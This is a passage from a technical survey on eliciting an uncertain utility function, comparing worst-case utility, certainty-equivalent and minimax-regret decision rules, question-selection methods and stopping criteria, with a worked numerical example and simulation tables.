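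With the question format of Chen and colleagues, the calculation is even simpler. Each time the respondent takes a sure amount r over a chance p of the best outcome, the answer places a point (r, p) that the curve cannot pass below. The lowest concave curve over these points and the two endpoints is itself a member of the ambiguity set. Every option therefore has its lowest expected utility under this one curve, and the worst-case rule amounts to ordinary expected utility with straight lines between the points. An analyst who adopted the rule to avoid relying on one fitted curve ends up relying on one after all. (Comparisons between more complicated lotteries need not leave a single lowest function.)

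This curve is also an odd basis for a cautious rule. Before the first question it is the straight line u(y) = y, under which expected utility equals average payoff, so the rule recommends what someone indifferent to risk would choose. The curve doesn't move when the respondent takes a lottery, because that answer only lowers the upper limit. For the respondent with u(y) = √y, who took the lottery in the first question, the rule therefore still ranks options by average payoff. It recommends a 35% chance of 100 dollars over a certain 30 dollars, although the certain 30 dollars have a utility of 0.55 for them and the lottery only 0.35. Armbruster and Delage warn that worst-case utility tends to favor risk-neutral choices and that it depends on the normalization.

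In this example, the rule's choice depends on the normalization. If we instead set u(0) = 0 and u(0.3) = 1, by dividing each function by its own value at 0.3, every function still represents the same preferences. But X now has a utility of 1 under all of them, while Y's can be as low as 0.775, so the rule favors X. The choice changes because rescaling each function by a different amount changes which function gives an option its lowest value. Multiplying all the functions by the same number would not have affected the choice.

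Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, argue in a related setting that a decision should not depend on which of several equivalent utility functions represents a person's preferences. They criticize an established model that adds the cash consumed today to the expected utility of the money left for later. In that model, replacing u with 100u changes how much the person should consume. Wu and Xu solve this by using the utility of the cash instead of the cash itself. When the utility function is uncertain, however, they too take the minimum over a set of functions. The decision then stays the same if every function in the set is multiplied by 100, but it can change if only some of them are.

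The usual normalization is most defensible when it has a meaning of its own. Hu and Mehrotra, for example, interpret u(y) as the probability that y meets an uncertain target. Probabilities can't be rescaled, and the worst-case rule then maximizes the lowest possible probability of success. A respondent who needs an unknown sum for a repair might want that. For most others, the endpoints of 0 and 100 dollars reflect only the range of payoffs that the analyst happened to consider. The rule is also overly conservative when the ambiguity set is large, a problem that Zhang and colleagues reduce by adding a correction to their model.

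### Worst-case certainty equivalents

A certainty equivalent is an amount of money, so it stays the same however the analyst scales u. X is worth 30 dollars under every function in the set. Y, a coin flip for 10 or 100 dollars, can be worth anything from about 10 to 55 dollars. The upper figure comes from the lowest curve, which is straight from 0.1 to 1, so Y is worth its average payoff. The lower figure comes from the function that rises at the maximum slope to 1 at y = 0.1 and stays flat from there. A respondent with that function has no use for more than 10 dollars, so Y is worth only 10 dollars to them. The respondent in the example would value Y at about 17 dollars.

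Bisection over linear programs finds the option with the highest worst-case certainty equivalent. The analyst picks an amount c and maximizes, over the options, the lowest value of E[u(option)] − u(c) across the plausible functions. The term u(c) is one more unknown utility, so duality works as before. If the result is zero or more, some option is worth at least c under every function and the analyst tries a higher c; otherwise, the analyst tries a lower one. For Y alone and c = 0.3, the lowest difference is 0.775 − 1 = −0.225, so Y's worst-case certainty equivalent must be below 0.3. Each step halves the remaining interval, so ten steps narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range.

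*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) shows which preferences this rule describes. It keeps completeness, transitivity, continuity and the assumption that more money is better, but replaces the independence axiom with a weaker one, negative certainty independence. Under this axiom, if a person finds a lottery at least as good as a sure amount, they must still find it at least as good after both are mixed with the same third lottery. A preference for the sure amount may reverse after mixing, because the amount can lose its special appeal once it is no longer sure.

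People often behave this way. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% of 95 subjects preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. A second problem divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. More than half of the subjects chose the certain 3,000 in the first problem and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second, which violates the independence axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that a person who considers just two utility functions, and values each option at the lower of its two certainty equivalents, can make both choices.

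Another of their theorems, closer to the analyst's problem, concerns a person whose preferences satisfy independence but leave some pairs of options unranked. If the person ranks those pairs by the maxim "when in doubt, go with certainty," the only consistent way to do so is to rank every option by its lowest certainty equivalent. Maccheroni's worst-case utility rule violates the maxim because it gives even a sure amount a different value under each function. For example, X's utility ranges from 0.65 to 1 even though X pays 30 dollars for certain.

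These results make a good case for the rule when respondents are unsure of their own utility function, but a weaker one when the respondent has a definite utility function and only the analyst is uncertain about it, as Chen and colleagues assume. Such a respondent has no special attraction to certainty, so the rule can recommend the option they like less. If the choice is between a certain 11 dollars and Y, the coin flip for 10 or 100 dollars, the rule recommends the 11 dollars because Y's worst-case certainty equivalent is only about 10. Yet even the very cautious respondent in the example would prefer Y, which has an expected utility of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the certain 11 dollars.

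The problem comes from the steepest functions in the set. A 99% chance of 100 dollars has a worst-case certainty equivalent of 9.90 dollars when L = 10. With L = 100 and no answers yet, it falls to 99 cents. A large Lipschitz bound barely increases the area between the highest and lowest curves, but it can lead this rule to far too cautious choices. An analyst who wants to use the rule should first ask some questions that test for extreme caution.

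### Minimizing the largest regret

The regret rule compares how much the respondent could lose by taking each option. Taking X instead of Y loses at most 0.775 − 0.65 = 0.125 in utility, which happens if the true function is the lowest curve. Taking Y instead of X loses 1 − 0.775 = 0.225 if the true function reaches 1 at 0.3, so X is the safer recommendation. In the choice between 11 dollars and Y, the rule favors Y, because taking the 11 dollars could lose 0.22 and taking Y at most about 0.05. The rule gives the respondent the better option in both cases.

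An option's largest regret is easy to calculate when the list of options is short. For each ordered pair, a linear program finds the utility function under which the second option beats the first by the most. An option's largest regret is the largest margin by which any other option beats it. Boutilier and colleagues found an even faster method for when each utility has its own upper and lower bounds, independent of the others. The largest loss from choosing one option instead of another is then the alternative's upper bound minus the chosen option's lower bound.

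Comparison answers and concavity link the utilities to one another, so this shortcut no longer works. In the example, X's utility lies between 0.65 and 1, and Y's expected utility lies between 0.775 and 1. The shortcut would give a regret of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 for X and 1 − 0.775 = 0.225 for Y, so the analyst would wrongly recommend Y. No single function gives X a utility of 0.65 and Y an expected utility of 1, because Y's expected utility can be 1 only if u(0.1) = 1, and then u(0.3) = 1 too.

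Minimizing the maximum regret is harder when there are too many options to list. Vayanos and colleagues want to recommend a policy for allocating about 22,000 places in housing programs to an estimated 58,000 homeless people in Los Angeles, and there are too many possible policies to compare every pair. The analyst has to search for the worst utility function and the best rival option at the same time. For a given option, the regret against the best rival is a convex function of the unknown utilities, and convex functions are usually hard to maximize. The maximum lies at a corner of the ambiguity set, but a set with many constraints can have too many corners to check. Worst-case utility avoids this problem because computing it means minimizing a linear function, which can be done using duality. For regret, Boutilier and colleagues use integer programs with constraint generation. They find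 the best option against a short list of rivals, search for a rival and a utility function that would cause a larger regret, add them to the list, and repeat until the search finds nothing worse.

The standard objection to minimax regret is that it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the order of the others. The worst-case utility and certainty equivalent rules satisfy it, since each gives an option a number that does not depend on what else is available. Regret does depend on it. Keep the ambiguity set of the example and consider three new options:

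- A pays 0.1 for sure, so its utility is u(0.1).
- B pays 1 with probability 0.4, 0.1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility is 0.4 + 0.4·u(0.1).
- C pays 1 with probability 0.78 and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility is 0.78.

If only A and B are available, A's largest regret is 0.07, when u(0.1) = 0.55, and B's is 0.2, when u(0.1) = 1, so the rule recommends A. If C is also available, A's largest regret rises to 0.78 − 0.55 = 0.23, B's stays at 0.2, and C's is 0.22. The rule now recommends B, although the analyst has learned nothing new about how the respondent compares A with B. No function in the set ranks B first among the three.

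Boutilier and colleagues accept that regret has this property, and they mention that Savage, who introduced the idea, could offer no "categorical" defense of it. They reply that most of the criticism concerns regret as an account of how people make their own decisions, whereas they use it to measure how much utility the user might lose from a recommendation because the software doesn't know the user's utility function. On that view, C is relevant because, once it is available, a respondent who would have preferred it loses much more by receiving A. B is never the best of the three options, but its possible loss is the smallest.

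Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and interprets violations of the principle as the observable sign that a decision maker perceives ambiguity. This fits the present problem well because, if only one utility function remained, minimizing regret would be the same as maximizing expected utility, and adding an option could never reverse the order of two others.

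The dependence on other options is still a practical problem, because options change. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, elicited preferences about the results of policies for allocating donor hearts. The feasible policies change with the supply of donors, the patients and clinical practice. A regret bound for one set of options does not generally hold for another, so an analyst who relies on such a bound has to recalculate it when new options appear.

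Another common complaint is that regret is too pessimistic, and that an analyst should assign probabilities to the utility functions and maximize the average expected utility. Such probabilities are hard to find, and Boutilier and colleagues point out that the average loss cannot exceed the largest regret, whatever probabilities someone later proposes. They also give an example from procurement, where clients of automated elicitation software did not want to miss possible savings, even if the odds of missing them were low. These clients wanted a guarantee about their own purchase, which a good average over many purchases did not give them. The procurement example supports worst-case rules in general, but regret is the one that directly limits the loss from not knowing u.

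### Regret as a ratio

Regret also depends on the normalization. With u(0) = 0 and u(0.3) = 1, the largest regrets of X and Y become 0.19 and 0.225, so X is still better but by much less. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, a recent paper in *Management Science*, addresses this by measuring regret as a ratio. For each utility function, the ratio is the chosen option's value divided by the best available option's value, and the method selects the option whose lowest ratio is highest. In the example, X achieves at least 0.65/0.775, or 84%, of the best possible utility under every function, while Y can achieve as little as 77.5%. Multiplying any function by a positive number leaves these percentages unchanged.

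The paper mainly concerns decisions with several criteria, such as the price and emissions of a car, when nobody knows how much weight each criterion should have. Absolute regret then changes with the units of each criterion, so measuring emissions in grams instead of kilograms could change the recommendation. The ratio avoids this problem and is surprisingly easy to compute. If the weights could be anything, the ratio is lowest when all the weight is on one criterion, so the analyst only has to find the best score on each criterion separately. For example, a car that reaches 80% of the best achievable score on one criterion and 60% on the other reaches at least 60% of the best weighted score, whatever the weights are.

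However, ratios are meaningful only if zero is, and the zero of utility is arbitrary. Suppose the analyst measures utility from the lowest payoff that either option can give, 0.1, by subtracting u(0.1) from every value. (This excludes the one function with u(0.1) = 1, under which both options would be worth nothing.) Y now always achieves half of the distance from u(0.1) to 1, while X achieves between 2/9 and all of it. The lowest ratios become 44% for X and 50% for Y, so the recommendation switches to Y. Relative regret thus removes the dependence on only one of the two arbitrary numbers in the normalization. The remaining dependence matters less where zero has a natural meaning, such as no profit or no patients saved.

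Zilberstein and colleagues used a similar ratio to judge policies after the elicitation. They aggregated their participants' answers into a single utility function and compared each policy with the best result possible in hindsight. The current US policy for allocating donor hearts achieved 66% of that result, and the policy they optimized for the elicited utility achieved 95%. These percentages are easier to interpret than differences in utility, but they do not include a worst case over the utility functions consistent with the answers.

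### Worst-case rules against fitted curves

Armbruster and Delage used a simulated portfolio problem to test how much the caution of worst-case rules worsens decisions. They compared portfolios chosen by these rules with those chosen by fitting a curve to the investor's answers to pairwise questions. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, with 5, 20 or 80 answers. Because the investor was simulated, they could judge each portfolio by the investor's true preferences, which an adviser can't do for a real client.

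After only 5 answers, a fitted exponential curve led to better portfolios on average than the worst-case rules did. But its first percentile, the level that all but the worst 100 of the 10,000 runs reached, was lower. The exponential formula guesses the parts of the utility function that five answers don't determine. The guess is usually close enough to the truth to improve the portfolio, and a worst-case rule gives up part of the return by working without such a guess. Occasionally the guess is far off, and the investor ends up with a portfolio that a worst-case rule would have avoided.

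The average is the natural measure for a firm that advises thousands of clients and bears the total result. A client choosing a pension once may care more about the first percentile. Further answers should make the choice between the worst-case rules less important, because the rules' recommendations can differ less when the ambiguity set is smaller. Further answers help an exponential fit less if the true curve has another shape, because they can't correct the formula.

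## Choosing which questions to ask

After the first answer in the example, the option with the smallest worst-case regret is X, the certain 30 dollars, but its regret could still be as high as 0.125 in utility. Another question may lower that figure. But respondents tire and answer less carefully as a questionnaire goes on, so the analyst has to get as much as possible from each question. Many methods choose questions that shrink the ambiguity set quickly, whatever decision comes later, while others choose questions for their effect on one particular decision.

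### A sure amount against a lottery

Most methods for eliciting a utility curve use the same question format as the example, a choice between a sure amount r and a lottery that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Vayanos and colleagues call this a bound query or gamble query, since the answer shows whether u(r) is above or below p. The analyst chooses only r and p.

Suppose that, for a given r, u(r) ranges from a to b across the functions in the set. If the respondent takes the sure amount, the interval from p to b remains, and if they take the lottery, a to p remains. Setting p at the midpoint, (a + b)/2, halves the interval whichever they choose. With any other p, one of the answers would leave more than half, and if p were outside the interval, the analyst would already know the answer.

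Setting p at the midpoint ensures that either answer halves the interval, but it doesn't make the two answers equally likely. Before the first question, u(0.1) could be anything from 0.1 to 1, and only a very cautious person has a value above the midpoint of 0.55. An analyst who expected most clients to have a u(0.1) of around 0.3 would learn more on average by setting p = 0.3, but if a client then took the sure amount, 78% of the interval would remain. Midpoint questions also become harder to answer as the interval narrows, because p gets closer to the probability at which the client is indifferent, where mistakes are most likely.

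### Random questions

The simplest way to choose r is to draw it uniformly at random from the whole range and then set p at the midpoint. Armbruster and Delage tested this method, called random utility split, among others. It takes almost no computation, but many draws fall where the bounds on the curve are already close together. Chen and colleagues give the example of drawing r = 0.7 for the first question, which makes p = 0.85. If the respondent takes the 70 dollars, the area between the highest and lowest possible curves falls from 0.45 to 0.375. The same answer at r = 0.1 would have reduced it to 0.225.

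Random relative utility split draws both outcomes of the lottery at random and places the sure amount halfway between them. With outcomes of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the sure amount is 0.5. The respondent's choice then depends on how far u has climbed by the halfway point, as a share of its total climb from 0.2 to 0.8:

(u(0.5) − u(0.2)) / (u(0.8) − u(0.2)).

For a concave function, this share ranges from one half, when the curve is straight, to 1, when the curve is flat from 0.5 onward. The analyst therefore sets p to the midpoint, 0.75, and offers a choice between 0.5 for sure and a gamble with a 75% chance of 0.8 and a 25% chance of 0.2. Such questions measure how sharply the curve bends within a limited stretch. They are useful for an investor whose possible payoffs all lie in that stretch, but they reveal little about how high the curve is there.

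In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with L = 10, the highest function in the initial set rises to 1 at y = 0.1 and stays there. If both outcomes of the lottery are above 0.1, this function gives the sure amount and the lottery the same utility, 1, so it is consistent with either answer. The first 21 questions of the random relative split did not rule it out.

### Asking where the gap is widest

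The maximum utility split of Chen and colleagues replaces the random draw. The analyst asks about the amount at which the highest and lowest possible utilities are furthest apart, and sets p at the midpoint as before.

The gap can have several peaks, so a search that climbs from one starting point may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. But between two neighboring amounts that the analyst has already asked about, the lower bound is a straight line and the upper bound has at most one bend. The gap can therefore peak only at one of those amounts or at a bend. The analyst uses linear programs to compute the gap at each candidate and picks the candidate with the largest gap.

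In the example, the first question was at 0.1, and the answer left u(0.1) between 0.55 and 1. That gap of 0.45 is still the widest, so the second question is again between 10 dollars and a lottery, this time a 77.5% chance of 100 dollars. The respondent's true u(0.1) is about 0.61, so they take the lottery.

The gap at y = 0.1 halves to 0.225, but the widest gap in the set only falls from 0.45 to about 0.435. A concave curve that is no higher than 0.775 at y = 0.1 must stay on or below the line 7.75y for larger y. This line reaches 1 at y ≈ 0.129, where the lowest curve is at about 0.565, so the widest gap is now there. The area between the bounds falls from 0.225 to 0.219.

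The questions move more quickly for other respondents. Someone with u(y) = √y takes the lottery in each of the first four questions, which are set at y ≈ 0.1, 0.18, 0.31 and 0.47. Each answer lowers the upper bound at a point a little further to the right, and the widest gap between the bounds falls from 0.9 to 0.47.

Maximum split is slower than random split because it searches for the widest gap. On a desktop computer, Chen and colleagues needed about 4 minutes to generate 40 questions with maximum split and 4 seconds with random split. Most respondents could tolerate a wait of several seconds between questions, so the delay is a small drawback if the questions are better.

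### Cutting down a set of weights

Market researchers had been choosing questions adaptively for years, in a setting where the unknown is a list of weights. They describe a product by N attributes, x₁ to x_N, and assume that a customer values it at

u(x) = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_N x_N,

where the weights v add up to 1. A customer who prefers product A to product B reveals that v₁(x₁ᴬ − x₁ᴮ) + … + v_N(x_Nᴬ − x_Nᴮ) ≥ 0. This inequality is linear in the weights, so the set of possible weights is a polyhedron, and each answer cuts off part of it with a flat plane. With three attributes and no negative weights, for instance, the set starts as a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line.

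Toubia and colleagues designed their polyhedral method so that each cut removes about half of the polyhedron, across its longest direction. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* describes the steps:

1. Find the analytic center, the point for which the product of the distances to all the faces is largest.
2. Draw an ellipsoid around this center that encloses the polyhedron, and find its longest axis. This is roughly the direction in which the weights are most uncertain.
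3. Follow the axis both ways to the points where it leaves the polyhedron. These are two extreme sets of weights.
4. For each extreme, find the product that a customer with those weights would like best, among feasible products worth no more than some amount D to a customer with the central weights.

The analyst chooses two products so that a customer whose weights are at the center of the plausible range is roughly indifferent between them, while customers at the two extremes prefer different ones. Suppose the analyst is most unsure how a traveler trades price against comfort. The two products might be a cheap, cramped seat and an expensive, roomy one, priced so that a traveler with central weights finds it hard to choose. Neither seat is better in every respect, so the traveler has to weigh price against comfort.

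The method works well in practice, but nobody has proved that it narrows the set to the true weights. The plane that separates the two products isn't always perpendicular to the longest axis, and successive planes can be almost parallel, so several questions in a row can shorten the set in much the same direction. The ellipsoid isn't guaranteed to shrink by any fixed proportion with each question, so it doesn't help with a proof either.

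Wei and colleagues obtain a guarantee by choosing the cuts first and then constructing products whose comparisons make those cuts. In each round, the analyst finds the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron and takes N − 1 mutually perpendicular planes through the ball's center. Each plane becomes one question. Whatever the answers, the remaining weights fit into a ball whose radius is at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) times the old radius.

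In the paper's worked example with three attributes, a simulated respondent has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The smallest ball around the initial triangle has a radius of 0.71, and its center corresponds to weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. For the first question, the analyst needs two products whose attributes differ by −0.70, 0.70 and 0.08, such as (0, 0.7, 0.08) and (0.7, 0, 0). The respondent prefers the first product, which has a utility of 0.374, to the second, which has a utility of 0.14. After the second question, the radius is about 0.45, a little below the 0.5 that the theorem guarantees.

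The second question, however, was a poor one, because the ball's center lies on the edge of the triangle and the second cut runs almost parallel to that edge. The respondent's answer removed only about 9% of the area left by the first answer. The opposite answer would have removed the other 91%, but few sets of weights would have produced it. The center of a ball that covers the whole polyhedron can be far from the middle of the polyhedron's area, so questions that meet the guarantee on the radius can split that area unevenly. The method also fixes all the planes in a round before the respondent answers any of that round's questions, which loses part of the benefit of asking questions in sequence.

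Both approaches also work for piecewise-linear utility curves, with the increases in utility between consecutive breakpoints replacing the weights. Zhang and colleagues adapted the polyhedral method this way and kept the simple choice between a sure amount and a two-outcome lottery. Such questions can't produce every cut, so the coordinate-wise method needs lotteries with more outcomes. For a curve with ten pieces, the respondent may have to compare two lotteries over the same eleven outcomes that differ only in their probabilities. The proof assumes that respondents answer correctly, which is much less plausible for such a question than for a choice between $10 and a 55% chance of $100.

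### Guarantees and simulations

Chen and colleagues prove that the maximum split eventually narrows the set to the true utility function, provided that every answer is correct. The Lipschitz bound ensures that two amounts close to each other have nearly the same gap. In a long enough series of questions, two must concern almost the same amount. The earlier question halves the gap at its amount, so by the time of the later question, that gap is at most half its size before the earlier question. The gap at the later question's amount is then the widest anywhere, but it can be only slightly larger than the gap at the earlier amount. The widest gap must therefore have fallen by almost half between the two questions.

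The proof also shows how many questions are enough. To ensure that every function left in the set is within ε of the true one at every amount, the analyst needs at most

(2k + 1)·⌈4L/ε⌉ + k + 1 questions, where k = ⌈1 − log₂ ε⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, k is 5 and the formula gives 11 × 400 + 6 = 4,406 questions. At one question a minute, that would take more than 73 hours.

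This number is a loose upper limit. The proof uses the fact that any 401 questions must include two about amounts no more than 0.0025 apart. It needs only six groups of 401, so a tighter count gives about 2,400 questions. More importantly, the proof never uses concavity, even though concavity lets an answer about 10 dollars narrow the bounds at 50 dollars too. A simpler version of the bound, 40L·log₂(m)/m after m − 1 questions, is even weaker. Two normalized utility functions can never differ by more than 1, but with L = 10 this bound stays above 1 until about 4,900 questions.

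Chen and colleagues know of no such guarantee for the random methods, but similar reasoning gives one for the random utility split. If the analyst keeps drawing amounts at random, questions fall repeatedly into every small interval, and each one roughly halves the gap there. The widest gap therefore shrinks to zero with probability 1. The advantage of the maximum split must then be speed, which simulations can measure.

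The coordinate-wise method has a more useful guarantee when there are few attributes. If the weights are nonnegative and the analyst wants every remaining set of weights to lie within a distance of 0.1 of the true one, the formula of Wei and colleagues gives at most 16 questions for three attributes, 80 for five and 450 for ten. In their experiments with weighted sums, the method converged about as fast as the polyhedral method, which has no guarantee.

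Chen and colleagues simulated a respondent with the utility function u(y) = (1 − e^(−6y)) / (1 − e^(−6)), which is less cautious than the one in the running example, and set L to 10. Over 50 questions, the maximum split narrowed the set faster than the random methods and the polyhedral method of Zhang and colleagues. After 80 questions, the highest and lowest functions were both close to the true one. The maximum split also did better than the two random methods in a 70-question test with an S-shaped utility function.

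They then simulated an automated investment adviser. Every four weeks the adviser asked a client a question and chose a new portfolio from five funds and cash, based on real weekly returns from 2020 to 2023. It used a single utility function halfway between two extremes of the ambiguity set. The table gives the root-mean-square difference, in percentage points, between the portfolio's weekly returns and those of the portfolio that the client's true utility function would have selected. Without any answers, the difference was 2.4.

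| Answers | Maximum split | Random split | Random relative split | Polyhedral, starting points 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | Polyhedral, starting points 0, 0.1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.95 | 1.88 | 2.07 | 1.73 | 1.56 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.69 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.28 |
| 44 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.05 |

With 11 answers, the maximum split came closer to the true portfolio than any other method did with 44. But the design of the test probably favored it. The client invested 10,000 on a scale that ran to 100,000, so every payoff was close to 0.1. When L = 10, the first question under the maximum split is at 0.1, and the better of the two polyhedral versions also started with a breakpoint there. A random draw is seldom close to 0.1. The difference between the methods might have been smaller for a client with payoffs around 0.6. All the results also come from one simulated client who never made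 a mistake.

### Questions that help the decision

If the analyst did ask thousands of questions and knew the utility function to within 0.1 everywhere, an option chosen with any function left in the set would have a utility at most 0.2 below that of the respondent's best option. In the example, one answer was enough to limit this loss to 0.125, because the respondent had only two options and most of the curve didn't affect the choice between them.

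The second answer did not help with that choice, because it left X's largest regret at 0.125. That regret is measured against Y, the coin flip for 10 or 100 dollars, and occurs under the lowest curve in the set. By taking the lottery, the respondent lowered the upper bound but did not change the lowest curve.

Boutilier and colleagues proposed a heuristic that picks the utility with the widest interval of possible values, considering only utilities that matter to the current recommendation and its strongest alternative. Here these are u(0.1) and u(0.3). After the second answer, u(0.1) lies in an interval of length 0.225 and u(0.3) in one of length 0.35, from 0.65 to 1. The third question is therefore whether the respondent prefers 30 dollars for sure or an 82.5% chance of 100 dollars. Their true u(0.3) is about 0.94, so they take the 30 dollars. The least favorable function for X now has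 u(0.1) = 0.775 and u(0.3) = 0.825, which gives Y an expected utility of 0.8875. X's largest regret has halved to 0.0625.

The question would have helped even if the respondent had taken the lottery. In that case u(0.3) could be at most 0.825, and the analyst would have switched to Y, with a largest regret of 0.05. The next table compares this question with two others the analyst could have asked at the same point. Each entry shows the option the analyst would recommend after the answer and its largest regret.

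| Third question | Respondent takes the sure amount | Respondent takes the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.129 against a 78.2% chance of 1 (maximum split) | X, 0.0625 | X, 0.125 |
| 0.3 against an 82.5% chance of 1 | X, 0.0625 | Y, 0.05 |
| 0.3 against an even chance of 0.1 or 1 | X, 0 | Y, 0 |

The respondent in the example would take the lottery in the question chosen by maximum split and the sure amount in the other two. The widest gap would be between 0.41 and 0.42 after any of these answers, but the regret would be 0.125, 0.0625 or zero, depending on the question. Shrinking the set and improving the decision are therefore different aims, and a question that is good for one can be useless for the other.

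The last question in the table asks the respondent to choose between X and Y. With two options this simple, an analyst would ask only that question. Using simpler questions to learn the respondent's preferences becomes worthwhile when the options are too numerous or too complicated to compare directly, like portfolios with hundreds of possible returns. The best of these questions need not have p at the midpoint. For the question at 0.3, a probability of about 83.1% would have limited the regret to 0.056 after either answer.

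Armbruster and Delage tested an objective-driven version of the random relative split, choosing questions for their effect on a portfolio problem. If the options change, answers to questions aimed at one decision stay valid but may be less useful. The answer about 30 dollars, for example, may be of little help when the respondent later chooses between payoffs of 2 and 5 dollars. An adviser who expects a client to return with many different decisions has more reason to use the maximum split. For a single large decision, such as where to invest a pension, it makes more sense to choose questions based on the options.

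### Planning several questions together

All the methods so far choose one question, or one round of questions, without considering what might be asked next. This can fail when an option has two strong rivals. If choosing the option could cause a regret of 0.125 against each rival, a question that lowers the regret against only one of them may leave the largest regret at 0.125. An analyst who looks only one step ahead sees no benefit in that question, even though it would reduce the largest regret when combined with a second one.

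Vayanos and colleagues plan the questions and the final recommendation as one problem. In their offline version, the analyst commits to a whole list of questions Q before hearing any answers. Let s be the pattern of answers, U(Q, s) the utility functions that fit it, and x the option that the analyst recommends in the end. For the worst-case utility rule, the problem is

max over Q, min over s, max over x, min over u in U(Q, s), of E[u(x)].

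The analyst chooses the questions assuming that the respondent will give the least helpful answers possible. The analyst then recommends the option that does best under the least favorable utility function consistent with those answers. Vayanos and colleagues formulate the regret rule in the same way. A question is worth asking only if its answer could improve the guarantee for the recommendation, so the analyst doesn't ask about parts of the utility function that don't affect the choice.

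In the online version, each question can depend on the answers to the earlier ones. For example, suppose u(0.1) initially lies in an interval of length 0.9. Ten questions about it, written in advance, can divide the interval into at most 11 parts, so the answers might leave a range of about 0.08. If each question instead tests the midpoint of the remaining range, ten questions reduce it to less than 0.001.

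Choosing questions in sequence is more powerful than choosing them all in advance, but it is also harder. An analyst choosing ten questions in advance from 100 candidates already has about 17 trillion possible sets, each with up to 1,024 patterns of answers to consider. A full plan for asking ten questions in sequence must specify the next question after every possible history of answers. Such a plan can contain up to 1,023 questions, even though the respondent will see only ten.

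Vayanos and colleagues prove that both versions are NP-hard, even with only two options to recommend, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They solve the offline version exactly by rewriting it as a linear program with some yes-or-no variables and adding constraints step by step. For the online version, they use a conservative approximation, which may not produce the best plan.

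One approach plans the questions together with the decision. It was tested on artificial data and on records from homelessness services in Los Angeles, where the questions ask policymakers to compare the outcomes of housing policies, such as one that is fairer and one that helps more people leave homelessness. The policymakers' answers were simulated. The approach did better than earlier methods, which supports using it when the stakes justify the computation.

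A list of questions written in advance is still useful when an agency wants to send it by mail or have every member of a committee answer the same questions. For one person at a screen, it is better to choose each question based on the earlier answers, and a simple rule that looks one step ahead can do this while the respondent waits.

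## Deciding when to stop asking

After three answers in the example, the analyst recommends X, the certain 30 dollars, over Y, the coin flip for 10 or 100 dollars. X could be worse than Y by at most 0.0625 in expected utility, but much of the utility curve is still unknown. The utility of 13 dollars, for instance, could be anything from about 0.59 to 1. Whether to ask a fourth question depends on whether the analyst wants to settle this one choice or to learn the respondent's preferences in general.

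### Regret, gaps and costs

The analyst can stop asking once one option is best under every utility function in the ambiguity set, because no answer that fits the set could change the recommendation. That option's largest regret is then zero. But when two options are almost equally good, reaching zero regret can take many questions about a difference that hardly matters to the respondent.

A tolerance avoids this. In *RIGA* (2023), a method for interactive search among a very large number of options, the analyst asks questions until some option's largest regret falls below a chosen number δ. Setting δ to zero restores the stricter rule. On the normalized scale, a δ of 0.05 means accepting a loss no worse than a five-percentage-point drop in the chance of getting 100 dollars. The same loss in utility can correspond to very different amounts of money. For the cautious respondent in the example,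 losing 0.0625 is like getting 22 dollars instead of 30, or 29 instead of 60.

Regret can take a long time to compute in large problems. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which concerns sequences of decisions with uncertain results, points out that an analyst who always halves the widest gap needs the regret only to decide when to stop, not to choose questions. Computing it only after every fifth answer, for example, saves time and wastes at most four questions.

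The analyst can also stop when the set of plausible utility functions is small enough, regardless of the decision, as in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. For a utility curve, that could mean stopping when the widest gap between plausible curves is below 0.1. This usually takes more questions, but the result remains useful when the options change. Zilberstein and colleagues warn that small regret over one set of policies does not imply that the analyst has learned the utility function accurately.

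Guaranteeing a small error in the estimated weights requires an even smaller regret. Let the true weights u and the estimated weights û be lists of nonnegative numbers, each scaled to length 1, and suppose that the options include every such list. The best option for the respondent is then u, with value u·u = 1, while the analyst recommends û, with value u·û. The regret is 1 − u·û, which equals half the squared distance between u and û. To guarantee that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true weights, the largest regret must therefore be at most 0.005, calculated over all possible options rather than only those on offer.

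Another reason to stop is the time and effort of asking, which *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) lists alongside an acceptable level of regret. Further answers cannot improve a recommendation by more than its current largest regret. In the example, a respondent who would not spend another minute to raise their chance of 100 dollars by six percentage points has no reason to answer a fourth question. When the regret outweighs the time and effort, the analyst has to estimate how much the next answer would reduce the regret. An analyst who looks only one question ahead may stop too early, because two questions may help together when neither helps alone.

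An analyst who can assign probabilities to the utility functions can instead compare the cost of another question with an average loss. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) does this by replacing regret with expected regret. Suppose that after the first answer the analyst assigns 20% probability to the lowest curve, under which Y beats X by 0.125, and 80% to curves under which X is better. The expected loss from recommending X is then only 0.025, which may not justify another question.

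When one kind of question costs too much to continue, another kind may still be worth asking. *QUIVER* (2026) compares questions by the information they provide per unit of cost. In its experiments, asking a user to adjust one feature of an option was worthwhile at up to about twice the cost of asking for a choice between two options.

### Stopping while the set is still wide

The table follows the regret and the widest gap through the example, with a direct choice between X and Y as the fourth question.

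| Question | Largest regret of X afterwards | Widest gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars or a 55% chance of 100 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| 10 dollars or a 77.5% chance of 100 | 0.125 | 0.435 |
| 30 dollars or an 82.5% chance of 100 | 0.0625 | 0.41 |
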